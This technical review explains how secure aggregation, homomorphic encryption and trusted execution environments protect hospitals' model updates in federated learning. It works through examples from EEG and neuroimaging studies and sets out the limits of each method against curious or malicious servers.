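Both arrive at the seed 10. The server has 11 and 19 but neither private key. With numbers this small it could try every possibility, but at the 256 bits that Bonawitz and colleagues used, no known method on an ordinary computer would finish in a useful time.

The hospitals need new masks in every round. If C used the same masks twice, the server could subtract one message from the other and get the exact difference between C's two updates. Earlier protocols therefore repeated the set-up in each round. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) is designed for training over many rounds, and its participants use long-term keys to derive new seeds each time. This suits hospitals, because the same ones usually take part throughout.

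### When a hospital drops out

Suppose C's connection fails after the hospitals have agreed on their masks but before C sends its message. The server has 14 from A and 2 from B, which add up to 16, but the true sum of A's and B's numbers is 8. The other 8 comes from the masks of 2 and 6 that C's message would have cancelled.

The server could ask A and B for those two masks, but in a large federation some of the remaining participants may also drop out before they answer, leaving more masks to recover. Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this by having every participant, including C, split its private key into shares and give one to each of the others before sending its update, in case it drops out.

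They use a method called Shamir secret sharing. Suppose C's private key is 15 and any two shares should be enough to recover it. C picks a random slope, say 6, and draws a line that starts at a height of 15. The shares are the line's heights after one, two and three steps, which are 21, 27 and 33. Anyone with the shares 21 and 27 can work out that the line rises by 6 per step and so started at 15. A single share reveals nothing, because a line from any starting height could pass through that point. The actual method uses modular arithmetic here too. To require $t$ shares instead of two, C uses a curve with more bends, which can only be determined from at least $t$ points.

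A and B send the server their shares of C's key. The server reconstructs the key from these shares, combines it with the public keys of A and B to regenerate the masks of 2 and 6, and subtracts them. This one key is enough to restore all of C's masks. An intermediate design in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), an earlier and shorter account of the work, instead split each mask into shares separately.

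This recovery creates a new danger, because C may only have been slow. If its message of $-4$ arrives after the server has recovered the masks, the server can compute $-4 + 2 + 6 = 4$, which is C's private number. A malicious server could do this deliberately by claiming that C had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each hospital add a second mask, the self-mask, to its message. The hospital generates this mask from its own seed and gives the other hospitals shares of that seed.

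| Hospital | Own number | Pairwise masks | Self-mask | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | $+7 + 2$ | 3 | 17 |
| B | 3 | $-7 + 6$ | 8 | 10 |
| C | 4 | $-2 - 6$ | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 20 | 32 |

If all three messages arrive, the surviving hospitals release their shares of the self-mask seeds. The server regenerates the self-masks, subtracts their total of 20 from 32 and gets 12. If C's message doesn't arrive, the server has 27 from A and B. It subtracts their self-masks of 3 and 8, recovers C's private key as before, removes the leftover pairwise masks, which total 8, and gets 8, the correct sum of A's and B's updates. If C's message of 5 then arrives late, the server can add back the pairwise masks to get 13, but C's self-mask still hides its update of 4.

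The server must therefore never obtain both secrets for the same hospital. With C's private key and self-mask seed, it could remove every mask from C's message and read C's update. For each hospital, the server can request shares of only one of the two secrets, and an honest hospital won't release shares of both.

Recovering from dropouts takes most of the server's computing time. In tests by Bonawitz and colleagues with 500 clients and lists of 100,000 numbers, the server needed about 2 seconds when every client stayed, 62 seconds when 10% dropped out, and 143 seconds when 30% did. The server regenerates only one self-mask for each client that stays, but when a client leaves, it has to regenerate the separate mask that client shared with each remaining client. A federation of a few hospitals might do better to restart the round with new masks, but that would be impractical with thousands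 of phones.

### A server that lies about who dropped out

A malicious server could tell some hospitals that C had dropped out and others that C had stayed. The first group would release shares of C's private key, and the second would release shares of C's self-mask seed. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues add a step in which each hospital signs the list of survivors it received. No hospital releases shares until it has seen $t$ signatures on the same list.

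How large must $t$ be? To get both secrets, the server needs $t$ signatures on a list that includes C and another $t$ on a list that doesn't. An honest hospital signs only one list. A hospital that is secretly working with the server may sign both. If there are $n$ hospitals and $c$ of them are dishonest, the server can collect at most $(n - c) + 2c = n + c$ signatures, so the hospitals are safe if

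$$2t > n + c.$$

In a federation of eight hospitals, the size of the German cardiac federation, $t$ must be at least 6 if up to two hospitals may be dishonest. At $t = 6$, two hospitals can drop out without stopping the round. With three hospitals, one of which may be dishonest, $t$ must be 3, so all three have to stay until the end. Small federations therefore can't both protect well against collusion and tolerate many dropouts.

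The proof also requires each hospital to know that the public keys it receives belong to the other hospitals. Otherwise the server could simulate every other participant and collect all of one hospital's shares. Bonawitz and colleagues note that phones can't check each other's identity without outside help. Hospitals should find this easier, since they usually sign a contract before they start and could exchange keys at the same time.

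Secure aggregation doesn't stop a hospital from doubling the values in its update or sending nonsense, and the server would have trouble noticing because it can't inspect individual updates. Bonawitz and colleagues left this problem open.

### Masks with a few neighbours

In the 2017 protocol, every pair of participants shares a mask, so 70 sites need 2,415 masks. *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) has each participant share masks with a limited number of neighbours, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of participants. Its version for an honest-but-curious server could handle a billion clients with the same overhead per client as the 2017 protocol has with a thousand.

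The choice of neighbours matters for privacy. If A shares masks only with B, and C only with D, the masks cancel within each pair and the server learns two separate sums instead of one. A chain of neighbours must therefore link all the remaining participants, even after some drop out.

### Secure aggregation on clinical EEG

In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, Rajabi and Toorani (2026) tested these protocols on 2,717 recordings from the Temple University Hospital collection of abnormal EEG, of which 1,371 are normal and 1,346 abnormal. A small convolutional network with 60,034 parameters classified each recording as normal or abnormal from the first ten seconds of 19 channels.

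The researchers simulated federations of 10, 40 and 70 sites on one computer and ran each for 100 rounds. Each site had 250 recordings in the smallest federation, 30 in the middle one and 18 in the largest. About a fifth of the sites only tested the model, so 8, 32 and 56 sites trained it. In each round, each training site made two passes over its recordings in batches of 16.

Rajabi and Toorani compared ordinary federated averaging and the 2017 protocol with four variants of their own, all built on Bell and colleagues' sparse network of neighbours:

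- The semi-honest variant protects against an honest-but-curious server.
- The malicious variant adds defences against a server that shows different sites different things. The server has to commit itself to one list of public keys, sites sign statements about who took part, and they release their shares only after enough neighbours have acknowledged them.
- Each of these also has a version with a notary, a separate party that helps the sites check the server's sum.

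The table gives the total time in seconds for the aggregation stage over all 100 rounds. The figures for 10 and 40 sites are averages of five runs, and those for 70 sites come from one run.

| Protocol | 10 sites | 40 sites | 70 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secure aggregation | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Basic protocol of 2017 | 11.3 | 178.7 | 813.7 |
| Sparse, semi-honest | 8.7 | 25.3 | 49.5 |
| Sparse, malicious | 26.2 | 48.2 | 75.7 |
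| Sparse, semi-honest, with notary | 32.0 | 97.8 | 174.0 |
| Sparse, malicious, with notary | 50.3 | 121.2 | 202.0 |

With 70 sites, the basic protocol took about 8 seconds per round and the sparse semi-honest protocol took about half a second. Nearly all the difference came from computation at the server. With 10 sites, the difference was under 0.03 seconds per round. Most medical federations are closer to 10 sites than 70, so they would gain little speed from a sparse network.

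The sparse variants could also protect hospitals less than the basic protocol. With 10 sites, they gave each site five neighbours, any three of which could reconstruct its secrets. Three dishonest neighbours working with a dishonest server could therefore expose a hospital's update, whereas the basic protocol set the threshold at six. With 70 sites, the threshold was 6 for the sparse variants and 36 for the basic protocol.

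The aggregation times leave out most of the added delay. A complete run with 70 sites took about 5 hours without secure aggregation and 7.8 hours with the sparse semi-honest variant, although the aggregation stage took less than a minute. The increase was about 55% at all three sizes. Rajabi and Toorani don't explain the rest of the increase. It may come largely from the extra messages exchanged in each round, which one computer had to simulate for every site. In a real federation, the delay would depend on the hospitals' networks and on how long the server waited for the slowest hospital.

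With 10 sites, the four variants classified between 79.2% and 79.8% of recordings correctly, averaged over all 100 rounds. With 40 sites they ranged from 67.4% to 77.7%, and with 70 from 58.6% to 66.1%. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The larger federations had only about half as many training recordings in total and far fewer at each site, so the decline doesn't show that adding sites harms the model.

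Whether secure aggregation itself lowered accuracy is unknown, because the researchers did not keep the accuracy figures for ordinary federated averaging and divided the recordings differently across protocols. The division can change accuracy considerably. With 40 sites, the semi-honest variant scored 70.4% without the notary and 77.7% with it, even though the notary only checks sums and can't improve a model.

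The researchers also had no usable way to group the collection's recordings by patient, so the same person may have had recordings at two sites or in both the training and test data, which could have raised the scores. The framework includes an optional tool for finding patients who appear at more than one hospital, but the researchers couldn't test it because the public recordings contain no identifying details. They also used the first 19 channels in each file without matching them by electrode name. These problems make the accuracy figures a poor guide to how well the model would work in a clinic, but they don't affect the masking.

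Rajabi and Toorani didn't test any attacks on the updates, with or without masks. The claim that the server can't see an individual update rests on the protocol's design and assumptions. That is a reasonable basis, but the experiment didn't measure how much the EEG updates would have revealed without masks, so it can't show how much harm the masks prevented.

The 70-site federation would have been a good place to test whether updates reveal recordings, because each update came from 18 recordings and about four training steps, and attacks on image data have succeeded against updates of that kind. The 10-site federation took about 32 steps per update.

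The simulations did not deliberately make any site drop out, so the timings are a poor guide to handling dropouts, the most time-consuming part of the protocol. In practice, an outage at one hospital could make a round take much longer than the times in the table, especially with the basic protocol. The server also never misbehaved, so the malicious variant's defences were not tested.

In a second EEG study, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for EEG-Based Biometric Recognition in AI-Enabled Epilepsy Detection*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined exchanges within random groups with an aggregation step in which volunteers help. They tested it on CHB-MIT, the children's epilepsy dataset, and report reliable detection. Their setting was consumer wearables rather than hospitals.

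### Checking the server's sum

When the updates are hidden, the hospitals can't tell whether the server added them up correctly, because only the server sees all the messages. A faulty or malicious server could leave out a hospital's update or return a different model.

The notary in Rajabi and Toorani's framework provides a partial check, adapted from an earlier method. Suppose each hospital's update has two numbers: $(5, 1)$ at A, $(3, 2)$ at B and $(4, 0)$ at C. The correct sum is $(12, 3)$. The notary publishes two random numbers, say 2 and 7. Each hospital multiplies its first entry by 2 and its second by 7, adds the results and sends the total, called a tag, to the notary. The tags are 17, 20 and 8, which add up to 45. The hospitals then do the same calculation on the server's answer:

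$$2 \times 12 + 7 \times 3 = 45.$$

If the server had returned $(13, 3)$, the result would have been 47 and the hospitals would have rejected the round.

Rajabi and Toorani acknowledge a weakness in the check. The notary publishes its random numbers before the server announces the sum, so a malicious server could choose a wrong sum that passes. In the example, $(19, 1)$ also gives 45. This would be much harder if the server had to commit to a sum before seeing the random numbers. Rajabi and Toorani therefore present the notary as a light consistency check and don't claim that it stops a determined server.

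The notary also relies on the server for the list of hospitals that took part. If the server leaves a hospital out of both the list and the sum, the tags still match. It would help if each hospital sent a signed receipt directly to the notary, which the researchers suggest for future work.

The notary also learns a little about each update from the tags. Five tags per round are far too few to solve for an update's 60,034 unknown numbers, but they do give the notary five exact facts about it. The hospitals have to trust the notary not to share these facts with the server. Adding this partial check roughly doubled traffic in the semi-honest variant, from 1.8 to 3.5 gigabytes over 100 rounds with 70 sites. The tags are tiny, so most of the increase probably comes from sending the full sum back to every site for checking.

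### Adding encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption is another way to hide the updates. It allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If the hospitals encrypt 5, 3 and 4, the server can combine the results into an encrypted 12 without learning those numbers or their sum. Phong and colleagues proposed this for gradients in 2017. The method doesn't use masks that cancel, so there are no leftover masks to remove when a hospital drops out.

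*Secure Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* (Stripelis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind, MetisFL, for models trained on MRI scans. At the start, a trusted program called the driver creates a public key, which can only encrypt, and a private key, which can decrypt. The server receives the public key, and every site receives both. In each round, the sites encrypt their parameters, the server computes the weighted average of the encrypted parameters, and the sites decrypt the result and continue training.

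With encryption, the server learns even less than it does with masks, because it never sees the sum or the shared model. *A federated learning architecture for secure and private neuroimaging analysis* (Stripelis, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the main reason for choosing encryption. The server can't use the shared model to test whether somebody took part, and it can't copy a model that the hospitals may regard as their own property.

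This arrangement is weaker than masking against collusion. Every site has the same private key, so any site could decrypt another's update if the server passed it on. With masks, a server colluding with one of eight hospitals would learn only the sum of the other seven hospitals' updates, provided the hospitals had set the threshold properly. The driver also needs protection, because whoever controls it can obtain the private key. Each site still decrypts the shared model in every round, so a curious hospital can examine it just as it could without encryption.

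In these experiments, on much the same eight-site brain-age task that the group used for its membership attacks, encryption added about 7% to the training time and left accuracy almost unchanged. *Secure Neuroimaging Analysis using Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption* (Stripelis, Saleem and colleagues, 2021) had already reported no loss of accuracy on the same kind of task. An earlier system by the group encrypted the whole model as one block, which became impractical for large models. MetisFL encrypts the model in pieces and processes them in parallel.

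*Secure federated learning for Alzheimer's disease detection* (2024) says that homomorphic encryption requires heavy computation, a drawback for training and running neural networks. This is compatible with the 7% figure for MetisFL, which uses encryption only for the averaging. Training, which takes by far the most computation, happens on unencrypted data at each site. The 7% also depends on how long training takes. When all the sites had equal shares of the data, each went through about 1,000 three-dimensional scans four times between exchanges. A small EEG network that trains in seconds might spend a much larger share of its time on encryption, though it would also have fewer parameters to encrypt.

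*Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Scheibner, Raisaro and colleagues, 2021) describes multiparty homomorphic encryption, which doesn't require a shared private key. Each hospital holds a fragment of the key, the complete key never exists anywhere, and decryption requires all the hospitals to cooperate. A dishonest hospital therefore can't read another's update, even with the server's help.

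Scheibner and colleagues argue that data protected in this way count as anonymous under the GDPR. Their argument is strongest for the encrypted messages, which no party can read alone. It is harder to apply to the trained model once the hospitals have decrypted it, because the European Data Protection Board requires a separate assessment of whether a model reveals anything about the people whose data trained it.

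Decryption requires every hospital's consent, so if one hospital's system is down, the others have to wait for it before they can decrypt.

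## What the sum and the finished model still reveal

When secure aggregation works as intended, the server sees only the sum of the hospitals' updates. Whether a hospital is still exposed depends on how many hospitals contribute to the sum, how alike their patients are, how many sums the server collects, and whether the server sends out the model it is supposed to send.

### Subtracting what you know

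With only two hospitals, secure aggregation doesn't hide their updates from each other. Either hospital can subtract its own share from the sum and recover the other's update if it knows the averaging weights. The masks then protect the updates only from the server.

If hospitals A, B and C hold 5, 3 and 4, any two of them can work out the third's value. B and C, for example, can together subtract their 3 and 4 from the sum of 12 to get A's 5. They don't need the server's help or any of A's masks. No aggregation protocol can prevent this, because anyone who knows the sum and all but one of the inputs can calculate the last input.

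Exposing one of $N$ sites exactly therefore takes $N-1$ colluders. With a million phones, 999,999 owners would have to conspire, but with three epilepsy centres, two are enough. If those two belong to the same hospital group, or the same contractor runs their training computers, one administrator could do the subtraction without the centres planning it. A small federation should therefore count independent organisations rather than hospitals when working out how many parties would have to collude.

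Aggregation is also supposed to hide where information came from. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes this as a separate goal, meaning that even if somebody recovers a training example from the sum, nothing should link it to a particular participant. This protects a participant far better among a million phones than among five centres, where a random guess is right one time in five and some recordings would be much easier to trace. In the wearable-EEG collection that Ali and colleagues used, only one of the five centres enrols children, so a recognisably paediatric recording would identify that centre.

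### A hospital that stands out

A large hospital can dominate the sum. In the federation that Baykara and colleagues simulated, CHB-MIT supplied 77% of the windows and so had 77% of the weight. If the four sites had masked their updates, and those updates had been equally large and unrelated to one another, the weighted sum would have had a correlation of more than 0.95 with CHB-MIT's own update. The server could then have treated the sum as that update with a little noise. Equal weighting, which the researchers tried in order to help the smaller sites, would have lowered the correlation to 0.5 and made CHB-MIT's update harder to infer.

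A small hospital can stand out too, if its update is non-zero where the others are zero. Suppose hospitals A, B and C send $(5, 2, 0)$, $(3, 1, 0)$ and $(4, 3, 6)$. The sum is $(12, 6, 6)$, and its last entry comes from C alone. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with four participants, where only the fourth has non-zero values in a quarter of the entries. In a neural network trained on EEG, this could happen if some units responded only to recordings of newborns and only one hospital had such recordings.

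Elkordy and colleagues consider such patterns unlikely in real training, partly because participants who draw their data from the same population will produce updates that vary in the same ways. But a newborn unit and an adult epilepsy clinic draw their data from different populations.

### How the leak shrinks as sites join

The same paper gives a formula for how much the sum can reveal about one participant. The formula measures the leak as mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit.

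Take a single entry of the update, and suppose that every site's value for it follows a bell curve with the same spread. For somebody interested in hospital A, the other $N-1$ values in the sum are noise, and together they have $N-1$ times the variance of A's value. A standard result of information theory then gives the number of bits that the sum reveals about A's value:

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{1}{N-1}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(\frac{N}{N-1}\right).$$

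That is half a bit with two sites, about a tenth of a bit with eight, and less than a millionth of a bit with a million.

An update has many entries, but they tend to rise and fall together. The total therefore depends on $d^*$, the number of independent ways in which the gradient can vary, which may be much smaller than the number of parameters. For one round, the bound is

$$I \le \frac{d^*}{2}\log\left(\frac{N}{N-1}\right) + \frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B},$$

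where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ is a constant that depends on how the gradients are distributed. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to $1/N$. Over $T$ rounds, the bound is $T$ times as large.

Elkordy and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server and sites with equal amounts of data from the same population. They also assume that each site computes one gradient per round and that the loss is smooth, which excludes networks with ReLU or max pooling. Sites that drop out or collude with the server don't count towards $N$. If one of three hospitals colludes, the other two are only as protected as they would be in a two-site federation. If two collude, $N$ is 1 and the bound becomes infinite, which agrees with the subtraction above.

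Although the bound falls as $1/N$, it can still allow substantial leakage in a small federation. In the smallest EEG federation of Rajabi and Toorani, eight hospitals trained a network with 60,034 parameters. If all the parameters could vary independently, the first term alone would allow about 5,800 bits per round, roughly four times the 1,400 bits that Elkordy and colleagues estimate a CIFAR-10 photograph contains. A bound that high gives the hospitals little assurance, though the true leak may be far smaller because $d^*$ is probably far below 60,034. The network also doesn't meet the bound's assumptions.

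The researchers also estimated the leak directly by training a neural network to measure mutual information in federations of 2 to 50 participants. With more than 20 participants and batches of 32, the sum revealed less than 5% of the information in one participant's batch of CIFAR-10 photographs, and less than 2% for handwritten digits. Five percent of the information in 32 photographs is as much as 1.6 photographs contain. These percentages are averages, so they don't show whether the leaked information is spread across the batch or concentrated in one or two images.

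Federated averaging gave similar results. The leak also fell with the number of participants when their data differed, although the theory doesn't cover that case. When the researchers ran the 2019 attack by Zhu, Liu and Han on the summed gradient, the reconstructed digits got worse at about the same rate as the estimated leak fell. This is good evidence that the leak shrinks as participants are added, but a typical medical federation has far fewer than 20 sites. If the leak is proportional to $1/N$, eight sites leak about two and a half times as much as 20.

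In *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024) ask when the other participants' updates would hide one participant's data without added noise, even in the worst case and not just on average. The other updates would have to vary randomly and independently of the hidden one, and they would have to vary in every direction that it could. The newborn example fails the second condition because nobody else's update varies in the last entry. They conclude that real networks almost never meet these conditions because they have so many more parameters than they need.

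### Telling two updates apart

Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) ran a worst-case experiment in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*. They gave an honest-but-curious server two possible updates from one participant and tested whether it could identify from the sum which one the participant had sent.

Of the 100 participants, 60, 70 or 90 took part in the round. They trained very small networks, one with 210 parameters on census records and one with 7,850 on handwritten digits. The server had access only to the first round, in which each participant made one pass over its data. It could estimate how the other updates would vary by simulating training on similar data. The researchers chose the two candidate updates to be as easy to distinguish as possible.

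On the census records, the server could get both of its error rates down to about 0.5%. Ngo and colleagues cite a reference that treats even 7% error rates as no privacy. The server did better still on the digits. Increasing the number of participants from 60 to 90 helped only marginally.

Why do 89 other updates hide so little? Suppose the participant sends either $+1$ in every entry or $-1$ in every entry, while each of $n$ others contributes a random $+1$ or $-1$ to each entry. In any one entry, the two candidates differ by 2, and the others' total typically strays from zero by $\sqrt{n}$, or about 9.4 when $n$ is 89. One entry is therefore a very weak clue. But the server has $d$ entries, and averaging over them shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the gap between the candidates grows to

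$$2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

With 210 entries and 89 other participants, the gap is about 3.1 standard deviations, and the server guesses wrong about 6% of the time. Real updates are easier to tell apart than this because the noise from the other participants is weaker in some directions. Ngo and colleagues prove that under similar conditions the gap for the worst pair of updates is at least $2\sqrt{d/n}$.

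For Rajabi and Toorani's network of 60,034 parameters, reducing the gap to one standard deviation would take at least 240,000 participants, and the server would still guess right about 69% of the time. Aggregating the model in small, separate pieces wouldn't help, because the server can combine the information from the pieces.

The results of Elkordy and colleagues and of Ngo and colleagues depend on much the same ratio, the size of the model over the number of participants, although they seem to disagree. Elkordy and colleagues emphasise that the leak falls as participants join. Ngo and colleagues point out that models have so many parameters that no realistic number of participants makes up for them, and this is the point that matters for a handful of hospitals. They also object that nobody can compute the earlier bound in practice, since it contains unknown constants.

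The experiment was narrower than its title suggests. The server had to choose between two whole updates it already had, not determine whether a particular patient had taken part. To test for a patient, it would need to know what the hospital's update would look like with and without that patient's recordings. At a hospital with hundreds of patients, those two versions might be nearly identical, which would make them much harder to tell apart than the pairs in the experiment. The result applies more directly where each participant is one person, as in the EEG study by Jia and colleagues.

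### When the participants change

A server that sees only the sum of the hospitals' updates in each round may still be able to work out individual updates by comparing rounds. Suppose hospitals A, B and C take part in one round and their updates add up to 12. In the next round C's connection is down, and the sum is 8. If A and B sent roughly the same updates as before, C's update in the first round must have been about 4.

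The subtraction works without breaking any masks, even if the hospitals use new ones in every round. It uses only the sums that the protocol is designed to give the server. Dropout recovery even makes the subtraction possible, because it gives the server a correct sum of the updates from the remaining hospitals.

The server can work out individual updates even if no round includes everyone. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three rounds and two participants in each. If A and B add up to 8, B and C to 7, and A and C to 9, the three sums total 24. That total counts every participant twice, so all three together hold 12. Subtracting each pair's sum from 12 gives 4 for C, 5 for A and 3 for B.

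In large federations, the server often picks participants at random in each round. Work by So and colleagues showed that this lets the server work out every individual model after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of participants. They assume the worst case, in which nobody's model changes from round to round. If the models change, the server has more unknowns than equations and gets only an approximation. In the example with C's lost connection, the estimate is off by however much A's and B's updates changed between the rounds.

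Updates change less from round to round when training is nearly finished, and a malicious server could keep them similar by sending out the same model twice. They change more if each site trains on a fresh random selection of its recording windows, as in Baykara and colleagues' best-performing federation.

*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) deals with a server that follows the protocol and combines the sums from many rounds to infer a property of one participant's data. This kind of attack, called property inference, might require only a rough estimate of the participant's update.

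To prevent this, So and colleagues put participants into fixed groups whose members either all take part in a round or all stay out. With eight participants in four pairs, the server can pick any two pairs for a round, but it can never separate the two members' updates within a pair, however many rounds it observes. If one member is absent, the whole group is excluded. In simulations with 120 participants, 12 of them chosen per round, groups of three, four or six reached about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 as random selection. Groups of 12 did worst, because a round could go ahead only if all 12 members of some group were available.

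Eight hospitals could apply the idea by treating the whole federation as one group and discarding any round in which a hospital is missing. They would then lose a round to every outage, giving up one of the main advantages of the masking protocol. A hospital that leaves permanently or joins partway through raises the same problem, because the server has sums from before and after the change.

Even when the participants stay the same, each round's sum adds evidence about the same patients. In Elkordy and colleagues' experiments, the leak grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Federated averaging leaked more per round than sending single gradients, but less in total because it needed fewer rounds. By the time a simple model could recognise 85% of handwritten digits, federated averaging had revealed about 0.06% of the information in a participant's data, compared with 0.11% for single gradients.

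### A server that alters the model

The results so far mostly concern a server that follows the protocol. A malicious server can also influence the updates, because each one depends on the model that the server sent out. The proofs behind secure aggregation don't cover this case, because they assume that the server has no control over what honest participants put into the sum.

Pasquini and colleagues showed that a malicious server can send different versions of the model to different participants so that the sum reveals one chosen participant's update. The attack works however many others take part, so having a million phones, which helped protect against collusion, doesn't protect against this. It would work even if the aggregation protocol were perfect.

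A less conspicuous version of the attack reveals a single fact about one participant's data, such as whether a batch contains a particular picture. In tests on small photographs, it was right about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128, and more than 96% in the worst case. Every mistake was a false alarm, often caused by similar pictures. Pasquini and colleagues didn't test EEG.

Two proposed methods let participants check that they all received the same model. In the first, each participant signs a short fingerprint of its model and sends it to the others through the server, and everyone stops if the fingerprints differ. The signatures prevent the server from forging a match. In the second, each pair of participants derives its mask partly from the model. If A and B received the same model, A might add 7 and B subtract 7, so the masks cancel in the sum. If they received different models,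 the masks don't cancel and the sum is useless to the server.

The second method needs no extra messages, which matters for phones that may go offline at any moment, but hospitals could use either. Both methods require participants to know one another's public keys, which masking against a malicious server already requires. The checks in Rajabi and Toorani's malicious variant cover keys and lists of participants, and don't establish whether every hospital received the same model.

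Neither method helps if the server sends the same altered model to every hospital, because the fingerprints will match. Each one then has to judge for itself whether the model looks normal.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that hospitals and other participants are in a good position to do so. They reviewed the known attacks that alter the model and found that none was both highly effective and hard to detect under realistic training conditions:

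- Some attacks add a layer to the network. Common machine-learning software either refuses to load such a model or ignores the extra layer.
- Others change the parameters by hand, which leaves patterns that a participant can look for before training.
- The hardest attack to spot produces its altered parameters by training, so they look natural. But it depends on batch normalisation, which many federations avoid, and on participants taking only one training step per round.

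Wang and Li also built a detector that checks the statistics of a model's parameters before local training begins. A participant that receives a suspicious model can skip the round before computing anything from its data. Wang and Li conclude that, with suitable detection, these attacks do not seriously threaten practical systems. They also suggest that realistic federations may not strictly need the detector.

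Du and colleagues agree that researchers assume malicious behaviour too readily, given how easily participants could notice it. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* adds that participants who detect such an attack have evidence of wrongdoing. The risk of being caught this way should deter a known organisation running the server under contract with the hospitals more than an anonymous operator.

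The argument is strongest for federations that take many local steps and don't use batch normalisation. A hospital whose EEG model uses it, or that sends single gradients, can't rely on that part of the argument. Detection also works only if somebody runs the checks, and a check designed for one kind of alteration can miss another. Wang and Li found that an earlier test, which looks for one example dominating the gradient, gave normal readings for an alteration that was obvious from the parameters. Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Gradient Puppeteer*, report an attack that they say exposes every example in a batch while evading participants' checks.

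Comparing models also would not detect a server that openly specifies an architecture that makes reconstruction easier, as the server did in Badiya and colleagues' experiments.

### The finished model

Secure aggregation leaves the trained model essentially unchanged, so masking the updates does not reduce what the finished model reveals about patients. Every hospital receives the model, and so does anyone the hospitals later give or sell it to.

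Gupta and colleagues' membership attacks between sites used only the shared models, so secure aggregation wouldn't have hindered them. It also wouldn't stop an employer from testing whether a clinic had trained its published seizure predictor on a job applicant's EEG. Rajabi and Toorani state that their framework does not protect against inference from the final model.

*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) makes the same point about a different kind of result. Several institutions look for shared patterns in measurements of donors' immune cells and release only a small set of patterns. Secure aggregation hides each institution's contribution, but the study notes that it does not limit what the released patterns reveal about a donor.

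The study therefore includes a membership test on the released patterns. The attacker uses them to approximate a person's data as closely as possible and measures the error. The patterns tend to fit the people whose data produced them better than they fit others, so a small error suggests that the person took part. Like the tests on brain-age models, this one requires the person's own data, but it doesn't require any of the messages that the institutions exchanged during training.

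A hospital that becomes worried about its updates can leave the federation before the next round, but it can't take back a finished model other hospitals already have. Those hospitals can run new attacks on the model for as long as they keep a copy.

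## What trusted execution environments change

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update, but it doesn't let the hospitals check which program the server runs or whether the server sends everyone the right model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor that shields running code and data from the machine's operator and can give outsiders evidence of which code is running. With that evidence, the hospitals can send their updates to a program they have inspected, without trusting the people who run the server.

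### What the processor isolates and what it signs

On an ordinary server, the operating system can read every program's memory. So can the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine into several virtual machines. A TEE blocks all outside software from accessing its memory, and it encrypts what it keeps in the memory chips to protect against physical attacks (Wilke, 2025). Both major makers of standard server processors offer TEEs. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

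Isolation alone wouldn't protect the hospitals' updates, because the operator could load a program that saves every update to disk. The hardware therefore takes a measurement when the program starts, which is a short fingerprint of the loaded code that changes if the code does. On request, the hardware produces an attestation, a report that contains the measurement and is signed with a key that the chip maker vouches for.

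An attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is harmless. A program that published every hospital's update would get an equally valid attestation. Someone therefore has to read the source code, and the hospitals have to be able to confirm that the measurement in the attestation matches that source. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that makes this possible because its code is open source and anyone who compiles it gets an identical program with the same measurement.

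Running less code inside the TEE leaves less to audit. The 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggested that a TEE could handle the aggregation while most of the other training software stayed outside it.

### One update, from the hospital to the sum

Suppose again that hospitals A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 3 and 4. With a TEE at the server, a round could go as follows.

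1. The hospitals agree on a program for adding up updates, and each works out the program's measurement from the source code.
2. The server's operator starts the program in a TEE. The program creates a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting, and the hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and the public key.
3. Hospital A checks the signature and compares the measurement with its own.
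4. A encrypts its 5 with the public key and sends it. The operator can store and forward the message but can't read it.
5. The program decrypts 5, 3 and 4 inside the TEE, adds them up and releases only the 12, with a signature.
6. The hospitals check the signature, so the operator can't substitute another number.

Phones make similar checks in a system that Meta runs on Intel SGX. According to *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), a phone confirms that the running program matches the published source, that it started with valid settings, and that the TEE itself produced the key material. The settings matter because even a program that matches the published source would release A's 5 unchanged if the operator had set the minimum number of hospitals to one.

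Step 3 is difficult to secure. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could divert a connection so that the client checked a genuine server but encrypted its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects products including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Attestation shows which software a machine is running, but not where the machine is or who controls it.

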